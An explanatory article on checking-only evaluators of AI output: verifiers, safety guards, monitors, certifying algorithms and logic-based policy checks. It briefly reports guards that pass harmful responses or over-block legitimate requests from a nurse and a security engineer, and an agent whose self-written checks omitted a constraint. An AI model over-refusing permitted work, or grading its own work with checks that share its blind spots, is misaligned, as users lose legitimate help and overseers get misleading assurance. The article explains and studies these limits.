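# Evaluators that check without generating: what they can and cannot catch

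## What is an evaluator that only checks?

A checking-only evaluator is a system that judges a proposed answer, plan or action without writing a replacement. The generator is whatever made the proposal, nowadays usually a large language model. Developers use such evaluators to block unsafe text, to pick sound solutions from a set of candidates, and to approve or stop the actions of software agents.

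The idea is older than language models. Blum and Kannan proposed a "program checker", which Mori and Itoh restate informally in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*. The checker may call the program under test any number of times. It does not have to output the function's correct value, but with high probability it must output "correct" if the program is correct and "incorrect" if the program is incorrect.

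In its general form the evaluator is a function of three things:

V(task, proposed output, specification) → accept, reject, abstain, or a score

The specification states explicitly what the output must satisfy. Researchers often leave one of the three arguments out of the notation. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses V(x, r), where x is a problem and r a response, and the value is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Its specification is always "the final answer is correct". The check in *BEAVER* (2025), a tool that verifies language model outputs, uses only the response and not the task. In both cases, the designer has fixed the missing argument in advance.

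### One idea, several names

The field has no settled name for these evaluators. "Verifier", "guardrail", "critic", "monitor", "judge" and "result checker" are all used, and they overlap. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applies "verifier" to four different things: a test for an identical text string, a program that decides whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, a language model that answers yes or no, and a run of the generated code against test cases. The first three compare the output with a known correct answer, but many evaluators have to work without one, or "reference-free". Two of the names can also appear in the same system. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes a "monitor" that stops a language model as soon as its score falls below a threshold, and a separate model, called a "verifier", that produces the score.

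### A rota for four nights

For example, suppose a hospital ward has three nurses, A, B and C, and needs one of them on duty on each of four nights. The specification has a single rule: no nurse works two consecutive nights. The generator proposes A, B, B, C. The checker compares each night with the one before, finds B on nights two and three, and rejects the schedule. The generator then proposes A, B, A, B. The checker accepts this schedule because no nurse works two consecutive nights.

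Now suppose that only C has the training for night three. The accepted rota is wrong, but the checker could not detect this because the specification contains no rule about training. This is a false acceptance, in which a checker passes an output that is wrong or unsafe, and it happened even though the checker worked as designed. *BEAVER* notes in passing that a verifier's guarantees are relative to the specification it states. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) borrows a phrase for this from space mission planning, where each reviewer can at best give a "no objection" certificate from his or her own perspective. "No objection" is a good way to read any checker's acceptance.

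The opposite error is a false rejection, in which the checker rejects an output that is right or safe. Suppose the ward replaces its rule with a requirement that the rota match last month's, which was A, B, C, A. The checker will now reject B, A, C, B, although that rota has no consecutive nights and puts C on night three. *Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, guards against this with a written principle that the verifier must not test a field for exact equality unless the task explicitly requires an exact match.

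With the original rule back in place, the example is small enough to count out in full. Three nurses over four nights give 81 possible rotas, which fall out like this:

| | Right rotas | Wrong rotas |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 8 | 16 |
| Checker rejects | 0 | 57 |

This checker accepts every right rota, so what Zhou and colleagues call its true positive rate is 100%. It rejects 57 of the 73 wrong ones, a true negative rate of 78%. The average of the two rates, called balanced accuracy, is 89%. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, prefer to measure soundness, which is one minus the probability, over all requests, that the checker wrongly approves something. Here soundness is 80%, but two-thirds of the rotas the checker accepts have an untrained nurse on night three.

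These figures are all correct and describe the same checker, but they assume that the generator picks rotas at random. A generator that had learned to avoid consecutive nights would pick only from the 24 acceptable rotas, and the checker would catch none of its mistakes. An error rate therefore depends on both the checker and the generator.

"False positive" can mean a false acceptance or a false rejection, depending on which result counts as positive. Bayless and colleagues count "valid" as positive, so their "near-zero false positive rate" refers to false acceptances. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) count "unsafe" as positive in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on a model that screens chatbot responses for harmful content. When they report 38% fewer false positives than in an earlier version of their model, they mean fewer false rejections.

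### Abstentions and scores

An evaluator sometimes has too little information to accept or reject. If the ward fills in its rota one night at a time, then after A, B the rule holds so far, but the next entry may break it. For this reason, Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes on checking systems while they run, gives the evaluator three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) states that the checker may announce a final verdict only when nothing that follows could change it. After A, B, B, the checker can announce false, because no later entry can undo the violation.

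Other abstentions come from the checker's own limits. Bayless and colleagues built a system that tests a chatbot's statements against a company's written policy. It has separate findings for statements that it cannot translate into logic, statements that are too long, and statements whose translations disagree. If a design does not allow abstention, someone has to assign a verdict anyway. When a verifier ran out of space before reaching a conclusion, Zhou and colleagues scored the case as half an acceptance.

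An evaluator that gives a score still needs a rule to turn that score into a verdict. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word) of a response. Lenin and colleagues' rule flags the response if the probability reaches 0.975 at one token or 0.70 at two in a row. They chose these numbers by searching over test data. Different numbers would give the same model a different balance of false acceptances and false rejections.

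### Two senses of "does not generate"

In the strict sense, an evaluator that does not generate is one that cannot produce text, such as HaloGuard 2.0. Its developers took a small language model, removed the component that turns its internal state into words, and added a layer with two outputs, safe and unsafe. Their previous guard, HaloGuard 1.0, was a language model that wrote out a label. They dropped that approach because writing a label after every token of a response would multiply the computation by the length of the label. Models that output only a score or verdict are called discriminative verifiers.

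In the looser sense, the evaluator may write any amount of text as long as it offers no replacement. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes models that produce a full chain of thought (written-out intermediate reasoning) and classify content against a policy that the user supplies. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows the model reasoning over the policy and ending its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. Zhou and colleagues study evaluators of this kind, which they call generative verifiers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents both kinds of evaluator in one product line: a generative guard that assesses finished responses and a streaming guard that uses classification heads to label each token as it appears.

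The looser sense is more useful for comparing systems, since in both senses the evaluator judges the generator's output without changing it. The strict sense matters for how much compute the evaluator uses and what a user can inspect afterwards. A written chain of reasoning gives the user specific steps to dispute, which a bare probability does not. But generating that reasoning takes more compute, and the reasoning varies from one run to the next. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* explains that its developers looked for a way to get ratings from a single pass through the model because, with sampled reasoning, they had to run the model several times on each item and average the results.

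### From a verdict to a repair

Evaluators also differ in how much they tell the generator. Kambhampati and colleagues propose a design in which a language model guesses plans and a bank of outside critics tests them, and they describe the critics' feedback as a scale. At the bottom is "No, try again". Next comes the same refusal with one fault named, then with every fault named. On the rota A, B, B, C, a critic at this level would add that nights two and three clash. At the top are what they call constructive critics, which suggest an alternative plan or part of one. A constructive critic might answer with A, B, A, C. (This clears the rule and still leaves an untrained nurse on night three, so a repair inherits the gaps in the specification along with everything else.)

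An evaluator that proposes an alternative is no longer only checking. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest building constructive critics on partial planners, which in effect puts a second, smaller generator inside the critic.

An evaluator that returns a counterexample, a concrete case that shows a claim can fail, is still only checking, though sometimes only barely. Suppose the generator had answered that two nurses cannot cover four nights under the ward's rule. The natural refutation is A, B, A, B, which is itself a rota. In an example from Bayless and colleagues, a chatbot tells a visitor that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park, and their system replies with a case in which the visitor buys park credit first and gets in. The system is still checking, because it returns evidence against the claim without rewriting anything, but anyone who reads that evidence now has a better answer than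 the chatbot's.

Product descriptions are a poor guide to whether a system only checks or also generates. Guardrails AI's *Logic Check* (2024) is labeled a validator, but its page says that it also attempts to correct the fallacies it finds. Logical Intelligence's *Kona 1.0* presents its model as "not a chatbot, assistant, or generator" and as the layer that decides which actions other software may take. But the company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) explains that in its sudoku demonstration the model produces a complete grid, scores it against the constraints, and revises the parts that break them. The system as a whole therefore generates, although it contains an evaluator. The company reports that it solved 96.2% of the puzzles, which is a measure of solving rather than checking.

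The same distinction applies to HaloGuard 2.0, a guard that only checks. It provides a signal to the surrounding application, which can then stop the response, send it to a human for review, or replace the rest of it with safe text. HaloGuard does not write that replacement text.

### The main kinds

- Rule checkers run fixed code over an output, like the check in *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) that rejects a response with more than one distinct final answer.
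- Logic-based checkers translate an output into formulas and let a solver decide whether it follows from the specification.
- Consistency checkers compare answers with each other, on the principle, from which Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, starts, that two experts who disagree on a test cannot both be entirely right.
- Discriminative verifiers are trained models that output only a score or a verdict.
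- Generative verifiers are language models that reason in writing before they give a verdict.
- Monitors watch a running system and can intervene in its actions.
- Harm estimators predict how likely an action is to cause harm, so that a fixed threshold can block it.

### Why people want them

People usually give three reasons for preferring an evaluator that only checks. All three are claims about particular systems, and none follows from the definition.

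The first is that checking can take little work. A finished rota takes three comparisons to check, however long it took to write, and a generator can sometimes make checking easier still by attaching a certificate, extra evidence that lets the checker confirm an answer without solving the problem. Trained guards can also need little compute. Lenin and colleagues report that their guard needs 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one H100, a data-centre chip, moderates 64 responses at once. A single response takes 22 milliseconds per token, so the saving depends on heavy traffic. But *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's recent launches. In domains such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and uses the reasoning model only on the content they flag, which suggests that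 it finds the model too demanding to run on everything.

The second is that a checker gives users only a small part to trust. If every plan must pass a sound critic, it does not matter how unreliable the generator is, and Kambhampati and colleagues base their case for guaranteed plans on this. But the argument holds only if the critic is sound. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) warned that building result checkers takes ingenuity and is error-prone, and applied formal methods to the checkers in LEDA, a commercial software library. Most deployed tools for checking running systems still have no machine-checked proof, according to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), whose own monitor has one.

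It can be hard to tell what a trained checker is checking. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of their guard on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned to judge the prompt and largely ignore the response. This worked in training because almost every unsafe response in the training data was harmful from the first token. The developers found the fault only because they designed a test for it, and then they retrained the guard. The guard is small, at 0.8 billion parameters, but nobody can read through it as one might read the ward's rule.

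Contrary to the third reason, an evaluator with no output of its own can still do harm. A strict checker will never write instructions for a weapon, but it can let them through. The developers of HaloGuard 2.0 report that, even after retraining, it missed 30.1% of the harmful responses on WildGuardTest, one of six English test sets. A checker can also do harm by blocking legitimate requests. Lenin and colleagues mention a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds and a security engineer who wants to understand an attack in order to patch against it. A guard that reacts to the topic will block both.

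## When is checking easier than finding an answer?

Checking the ward's rota took three comparisons, and with only 81 possible rotas, finding a good one was not much harder. As problems grow, finding an answer becomes much harder than checking one. The Clay Mathematics Institute's general introduction, *P vs NP*, describes a university that must choose 100 of 400 students for a dormitory, given a list of pairs who can't both be chosen. Checking a proposed selection means looking up 4,950 pairs, but there are more than 10^96 possible selections, too many for any computer to try.

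Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A problem is in NP if there is a test R such that, for every instance x,

the answer for x is "yes" exactly when some y passes R(x, y),

where y is at most polynomially longer than x and the test runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of x. In the dormitory problem, x is the list of students and incompatible pairs, y is a selection of 100 students, and R looks up the pairs. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time without any help from a y. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently asked in 1971 whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists think they are not, but according to the Clay Mathematics Institute nobody has proved that any of these problems is as hard as it looks. The difficulty may only show that programmers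 have not been ingenious enough.

Solutions to NP problems can be checked quickly against an exact test, but nobody has written such a test for a persuasive essay or a wise business plan. NP also concerns exact programs, not the judgment of language models. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (Wu and Yao, 2025) assumes that a language model verifies an answer more easily than it generates one, citing in part the common belief that P and NP differ. The assumption does not follow from that belief. We need experiments to learn how well models judge answers they could not have found, and a later section reports those experiments.

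### Claims about every case

A single valid selection of 100 students proves that the dormitory can be filled. Proving that it can't be filled requires showing that all 10^96 selections fail, so a checker can't confirm this by looking at any one of them.

Some problems do have a short proof of "no". Suppose the ward wants to divide its nurses into two teams, and certain pairs refuse to work together. A division that separates every such pair proves that the answer is "yes". But if A, B and C each refuse to work with the other two, one team must contain two of them, so no division works. The same holds for any ring with an odd number of nurses in which each refuses to work with the next. The teams must alternate around the ring, so the last nurse ends up in the same team as the first. Mehlhorn's lecture slides *Certifying Algorithms* use this problem, in the form of colouring a graph with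 two colours, to show an algorithm that gives a proof with either answer. It outputs a colouring when one exists and an odd ring when none does.

For constraint problems in general, nobody has found a type of proof that is always short when there is no solution, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Logic solvers can still write out a proof that there is no solution, which a separate program can check, but it may be enormously longer than the problem. *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021) notes that such proofs have allowed people to use outside solvers from within theorem provers, which are programs for building machine-checked proofs.

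Evaluators that work by running code are more limited, because they need something to run the code on. Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, gave language models sets of written requirements for email addresses, passwords and other strings, and asked whether all the requirements in a set could hold at once. One set is impossible because it requires an address to have exactly one "@", end with a full stop, and have no full stop after the "@". A model that answers "possible" has to supply a string, which a short Python function can test, but an answer of "impossible" comes with no string to test.

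The results show the limit clearly. The researchers used Python checkers that they knew to be correct and let GPT-4o, a model from 2024, try again whenever a checker rejected its string. The share of possible sets for which it found a valid string rose from 78% to 92%. The share of the 57 impossible sets that it recognised stayed at 49%. That second figure reached 93% only when they added a logic solver, which reasons about all strings at once, and told the model which requirements its earlier attempts had broken. (Code still has its uses here. A Python function easily tests whether a string reads the same backwards, which solvers find difficult.)

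### What no checker can decide

Some claims cannot be settled however long the checker runs. If a program eventually stops, the number of steps it takes is enough to prove it, because a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. *The P versus NP Problem* (2022), the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description, gives problems of this kind the same form as NP problems, where x qualifies if some y passes a computable test R(x, y). Unlike in NP, there is no limit on the length of y or the running time of the test.

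A claim that a program never stops does not always have a proof that can be checked. If it did, one could find out whether any program stops by trying every possible proof that it stops and every possible proof that it doesn't, until one passed. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. By Rice's theorem, if a property depends only on what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no checker can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether any input makes a program leak patient records. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation, ignores the result, and then leaks the records. The new program leaks exactly when P stops. We could therefore use the checker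 to decide whether P stops, for every P, which Turing proved impossible.

This result rules out only a checker that correctly accepts or rejects every program. A checker can still abstain on some programs, or reject everything it cannot prove safe, though the second kind will refuse many harmless programs. The result also does not strictly apply to a language model with a fixed limit on the text it reads and writes, since such a model has finitely many possible inputs. But there are too many to test in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 prompts of twenty tokens. Even a million harmless responses would not establish that no input causes harm, although one harmful response would refute it.

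### The shortest route

The claim that an answer is the best also covers every case, because it means that no alternative is better. Suppose four places, S, A, B and T, are joined by roads of these lengths: S–A 2, A–T 5, S–B 4 and B–T 1. A navigation program proposes the route S–A–T. A checker can confirm that both roads exist and that the route has length 7, but it can't confirm that the route is the shortest, because it has no other routes to compare.

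Suppose the checker also receives a label for each place, with 0 for S, 2 for A, 4 for B and 5 for T. For every road, it tests whether the labels at the two ends differ by no more than the road's length.

| Road | Length | Difference between labels |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | 2 | 2 |
| A–T | 5 | 3 |
| S–B | 4 | 4 |
| B–T | 1 | 1 |

All four roads pass. Travelling along a road therefore never raises the label by more than the road's length, and every route from S to T has to raise it from 0 to 5. If a route visits v₀ = S, v₁, …, vₖ = T, with w for the length of a road and d for a label, then

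w(v₀, v₁) + … + w(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ≥ [d(v₁) − d(v₀)] + … + [d(vₖ) − d(vₖ₋₁)] = d(T) − d(S) = 5.

No route is shorter than 5, including any that the checker has never seen. The labels are a certificate of this, so the checker doesn't need an alternative route for comparison.

To refute the claim that S–A–T, with length 7, is the shortest route, one needs a shorter route. The bound of 5 is not enough, because a bound below the proposed length may be weak. For example, the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 would pass the same test but prove only that no route is shorter than 3. The original labels can be used to find a shorter route. T's label is B's plus the length of B–T, and B's label is S's plus the length of S–B, so the route S–B–T has length 5.

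A checker can also require that every label except the starting one equal a neighbour's label plus the length of the road between them. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) states that when all lengths are positive, the distances need no further certificate. But if a road has length zero, the labels of the two places it joins could each satisfy this test through the other, even if both were far too low. The certificate in that study therefore also records the last road on the way to each place and the number of roads travelled, so each label's justification has to lead back to the start.

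Checking the labels takes a few operations per road. *Verifying Shortest Paths in Linear Time* (2024) gives the running time of the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest routes even when some lengths are negative, as proportional to the number of places times the number of roads. For 1,000 places and 5,000 roads, that is on the order of five million steps, compared with several thousand for checking. The advantage depends on the problem. Side constraints, such as a limit on total tolls, make it much harder both to solve the problem and to certify the solution, according to Sidorov, Correia and colleagues, who propose a proof system for routes with such constraints.

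### Certificates as a general method

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that produces, with each output, a certificate that the output is correct. The user then has to trust only the checker. Mehlhorn says that he and Stefan Näher were the first to make certifying algorithms the design principle of a large software project, the LEDA library, in 1995.

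A certificate can be quite unlike the answer it supports. Suppose the ward has seven nurses and wants to form as many pairs as possible for joint shifts. H gets on with everyone, P, Q and R also get on with each other, and the remaining three get on only with H. Someone proposes two pairs, H with P and Q with R. This is the maximum, because every compatible pair either includes H or lies within the group P, Q, R. At most one pair can include H, and a group of three contains at most one pair. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) describes the general form of this certificate, an "odd-set cover", which covers every compatible pair in this way using some single members and some groups. The number of pairs can never exceed the number of single members plus half the size of each group, rounded down.

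According to the same paper, trusting such a checker requires one proof that the program tests the condition on the certificate and another that the condition implies the answer is correct. The second proof is needed because even a flawless program is useless if it tests the wrong condition. Both proofs assume that the input is valid. If it is not, the checker may do anything, including run forever.

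Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies the idea to programs from untrusted sources. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only its own memory. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the owner's machine checks the proof against the code before running it. If someone tampers with the code, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the supplier does the difficult work of finding the proof and the owner rejects even safe programs that arrive without one.

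### A valid example and a valid proof

Checking that a solution works can be easier than checking that it is the best possible. A benchmark of olympiad problems includes an example from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025×2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112. A short program can confirm that a given arrangement of 2,112 tiles follows the rules, but showing that 2,111 would be too few takes a proof, because no arrangement can establish it.

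*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the two parts separately. The benchmark has 100 problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. For 50 of them, a model must write a proof and supply a concrete object, such as a colouring or a tiling, in a prescribed format. A Python program written for that problem accepts or rejects the object, and a language model grades the proof against a rubric, giving 0, 1, 6 or 7 points.

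Among the ten models tested, GPT-5.5 did best on these 50 proofs, averaging 72.3% of the available points, and 75.0% of its objects passed. Kimi-K2.6, from Moonshot AI, had weaker proofs at 66.3% but the same pass rate for objects. Qwen3.6-35B, a much weaker model, earned 24.9% for its proofs, while 40.5% of its objects passed. A pass rate and an average of rubric points are not quite comparable, but models clearly often find a valid object without a valid argument.

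When Zhang and colleagues examined solutions with a highly rated proof but an object that failed, they often found a hidden gap in the proof, such as a claim that the object exists with no way to build it. The proof grader had missed these gaps because it read the argument without testing the object. They reduce a high proof score when the object fails, which lowers GPT-5.5's combined score to 68.4%. The Python checkers make the opposite error when they reject a sound construction because a model described it in the wrong format.

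### Detecting what is missing

Few of the things people ask language models to write come with a certificate, which is evidence that makes an answer easy to verify. Without one, an evaluator has to detect when the text leaves out a better option, a necessary step or a required fact, even though nothing in the text marks the omission.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder this is than noticing a visible error. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had a model write step-by-step explanations leading to a verdict. After confirming that the explanations were sound, they left some unchanged and planted one error in each of the others. To create an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. To create a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that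 it conflicted with an earlier one. To create a hallucination, they added a detail found in neither the image nor the text.

Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They reported errors in 69% of the explanations with contradictions, 66% of those with hallucinations and 39% of those with omissions, compared with 16% of the sound ones. Six models that can read images did the same task and caught 70–94% of contradictions, 50–88% of hallucinations and 30–68% of omissions, depending on the model.

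Asking again was little help. The researchers ran the check five times on 50 explanations of each type, and 58% of the omissions went unnoticed all five times. The wording of the question mattered far more:

| Instruction to the judge | False alarms on sound explanations | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a factual or logical error? | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
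| The same task, with definitions of the three errors | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Check also for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

When asked the plain question, the judge flagged explanations with a gap only 11 percentage points more often than sound ones. With definitions, the difference grew to 59 points with no increase in false alarms. When told to look for a missing premise, the judge caught still more omissions, but it now also flagged half of the sound explanations, so the difference shrank to 40 points. Park and colleagues consider this circular, because whoever writes the instruction must already suspect the kind of error the judge is supposed to discover.

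These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. People often leave obvious steps out of arguments, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have filled in the deleted sentence without thinking of its absence as an error. That explanation would not apply to a missed contradiction.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) removes this ambiguity. It gives a model an original document and an edited copy, and asks which parts are missing. An ordinary file-comparison program would do this perfectly, so the models have all the information they need. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models identified inserted text with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, depending on the type of document, and scored 56.9% lower on average for deleted text. (F1 combines the share of reported items that are correct with the share of correct items that are reported.)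 The task became harder when fewer passages were missing. Reasoning models often wrote three times the length of the document and still did poorly.

One explanation is that a language model's attention matches the current position against representations of other text, and deleted text has no representation to match. Consistent with this, models performed substantially better when placeholders replaced the deleted text. But placeholders also show where text is missing, so the improvement does not establish the cause.

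Outside a benchmark, an evaluator has no complete original to compare with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* studied this situation by giving judges transcripts of medical consultations and the notes AI systems wrote from the recordings. Judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing, where 0.5 is chance. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three deployed systems, found that no change of wording fixed this when judges used their normal amount of reasoning.

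This result is less encouraging than that of Park and colleagues, whose definitions helped a great deal. The difference between the tasks may explain why. When a short argument is missing a step, its conclusion often no longer follows, and a careful reader can notice this from the text alone. A medical note that omits one examination finding still reads well, and the transcript contains many details that don't belong in the note.

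### Requirements that nobody checked

An output can also break a requirement that the evaluator never tests. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent had to schedule 36 operations at a hospital whose operating rooms shared one robotic scope. The agent wrote a program to produce the schedule and then wrote checks for the result, but it left the scope limit out of both. The schedule needed the scope in two rooms at once, so it failed an independent evaluation even though it had passed the agent's own checks. Ma and colleagues call this a correlated specification error. Chen and colleagues warn of the same danger in their string checkers, where a model's answer and the checker it wrote can share an error and so agree.

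VERAS, a system that guides an agent through such planning problems, separates the violations it has observed from the requirements it has not examined. Fixed code first tests whether the plan has the right files and fields. A "deterministic observer", also code, then tests the plan against individual constraints and reports each violation, with its size where that makes sense. It also records which constraints it covers. If the observer finds no violation but its coverage is incomplete, VERAS can call a "challenger", a language model that starts without the agent's history and searches the task description for requirements that the plan breaks. The challenger cannot edit the plan.

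For the rota A, B, A, B, a report of this kind would list the rule on consecutive nights as tested, with no violation found, and the training requirement for night three as untested. A bare "accept" would omit the untested requirement, which calls for another check rather than the repair a violation would need.

VERAS with GPT-5.4 passed 46 of the 107 planning tasks in ORAgentBench, compared with a published result of 38 for the same model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On the 34 hard tasks, passes rose from 7 to 12. In a test on six of the hard tasks, the full system passed five, the version without the observer passed three, and the version without the challenger passed none. This suggests that the challenger's search for unexamined requirements matters a great deal, though Ma and colleagues acknowledge that six tasks with one run each are very few. They also used the benchmark while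 developing VERAS and did not match the amount of computation used by the published baseline.

On ORAgentBench's hard tasks, VERAS produced 17 plans that satisfied all the constraints, but only 12 were good enough to pass. The benchmark can detect that a better plan exists because it compares each plan's cost with that of a verified reference plan and, where one is available, with a proven bound. VERAS had neither while it worked, so its own checks could show that a plan satisfied the constraints but not that it was good.

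### What a requirements list must contain

However, a checker can catch an omission if the specification states what must be present, because the omission then fails a test like any other error. Once the ward adds the rule that a trained nurse must work on night three, the checker will detect C's absence as easily as it detects a nurse working two consecutive nights.

The studies of medical notes tried this by having a model first list the facts that a note should contain and then check for them one at a time. In *One note in three*, the method caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission, but it wrongly flagged just 2.7% of the clean ones. This was a real improvement over judges that performed close to chance. Every flag also named the missing fact, so a doctor can act on it at once.

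The failures described above suggest what a good list has to include:

- A separate entry for each required item, so that the check can fail on that item alone.
- The circumstances in which the item is required, since a missing allergy warning is a fault only if the patient has an allergy.
- What counts as meeting the requirement, and where in the output. *One note in three* reports that the method misses an omission if the same content appears elsewhere in the note.
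- Requirements that connect different parts of the output, like the shared scope, which no single operating room's schedule would reveal.
- How serious each absence is, so that a trivial one does not block the output.
- A reference result or a proven bound, if the output is supposed to be the best available and not merely acceptable.

The list should also come from the task, not from the proposed output, or it will tend to leave out whatever the output leaves out. Someone has to write the list, which is a kind of generation even if the evaluator never writes a replacement for the output.

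It is also hard to check that the list is complete, because "nothing else is required" is another claim about every case. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on 240 answer keys, each meant to contain every valid answer to a question about words. The researchers either added two wrong entries to a key or deleted two valid ones, then asked a model to repair it. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small and old model, caught 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 15% of the deleted ones. A wrong entry is already in the key for the model to question, but the model has to think of a missing entry before it can restore it.

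A larger model from the same family, with 72 billion parameters, restored 38%. But when given complete keys, it proposed an average of 5.5 unnecessary additions to each, compared with 1.2 for the smaller model. Anyone using it to complete a requirements list would have to sort the real requirements from the invented ones.

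## How does a logic-based checker reach a verdict?

A company's requirements for its chatbot are usually already in a policy document, but they are written in ordinary prose, which a logic solver can't use. Bayless and colleagues built Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which uses language models to translate the policy and the chatbot's answer into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, then determines whether the answer follows from the policy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has sold ARc since 2025 and recommends it for fields such as health care and finance.

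### From a policy to rules

ARc starts by splitting the policy into short passages. A language model reads each passage, picks out the statements that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. For a park's admission policy, one variable records whether the visit falls in the low season, and one rule sets the low-season fee at 75% of the regular fee:

isLowSeason → admissionFee = 0.75 × baseFee

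If the model makes a syntax error in a rule, ARc sends the rule back for repair. ARc then combines the rules from all the passages. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so ARc merges variables whose descriptions are similar enough.

The rules use a small logical language. A variable can be true or false, a number, or one option from a fixed list. Rules combine variables with "and", "or", "not", "if … then", arithmetic and comparisons. They can't express "for every" or "there is some". Bayless and colleagues think policies written for people seldom need these in any complicated form. The rules also can't examine text letter by letter. In its product documentation page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, AWS recommends using ordinary code to test whether a password meets its requirements.

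People who know the policy can review the rules before the chatbot goes into service. ARc flags unused variables and contradictory rules. It also uses fixed templates to display the rules in English, so there is no language model that could misstate them. Reviewers can supply test questions with the verdicts they expect. But review gets harder as policies grow. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

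### From an answer to a claim

Next, ARc translates the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into premises and a conclusion. The premises are the facts that the conversation takes as given, and the conclusion is what supposedly follows from them. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that the park will admit them. A longer answer may contain several pairs of premises and conclusions.

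Three language models translate the answer separately, because any one of them may misread it. For premises P and a conclusion C, ARc's confidence score is the share of translations T that satisfy two conditions:

T ⊨ (P → C) and T ⊭ ¬P

The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the right side is true whenever the left side is. The first condition lets a translation support a claim even if it expresses the claim differently. The second excludes translations that support a claim only because they contradict its premise. For example, a translation that makes the visitor 40 contradicts the premise that the visitor is over 65. Without the second condition, this translation would support every claim about visitors over 65, because "if P then C" is automatically true when P is false.

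By default, ARc gives a claim a verdict only if all three translations agree. If two models translate an answer as "the park will not admit the visitor" and the third as "the park will admit the visitor", the claims score 2/3 and 1/3, and neither gets a verdict.

### Four verdicts and three abstentions

Let M stand for the policy's rules. The verdict depends only on whether M, P and C can all be true together, and whether M, P and ¬C ("not C") can all be true together. The table applies both tests to the hospital ward's rule that no nurse works two consecutive nights.

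| Verdict | Logical condition | M, P and C possible? | M, P and ¬C possible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | yes | no | B works night two, so B is off on night three |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | no | yes | B works night two, so B also works night three |
| Satisfiable | M ∧ P entails neither C nor ¬C | yes | yes | B works night two, so B also works night four |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | no | no | B works nights two and three, so B is off on night four |

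"Satisfiable" means only that the conclusion could be true. The ward's rule allows B to work on night four but doesn't require it. ARc accepts an answer only if the verdict is Valid.

The checker has to test for Impossible first. If the premises contradict the rules, no case satisfies both, so every conclusion follows, and so does its opposite. The example in the last row therefore also meets the conditions for Valid and Invalid. Without the separate test, a checker could approve any claim about a nurse who works nights two and three.

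Three other findings are abstentions:

- TranslationAmbiguous: the translations disagree too much. ARc returns two of them with a situation that fits one but not the other.
- NoTranslations: the policy has no variables for what the text says.
- TooComplex: the text or its translation is too long, or the arithmetic is too hard for the solver. Exponents can cause this.

A verdict of "impossible" is also close to an abstention, since it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. The fault may be in the customer's question or in the policy's own rules.

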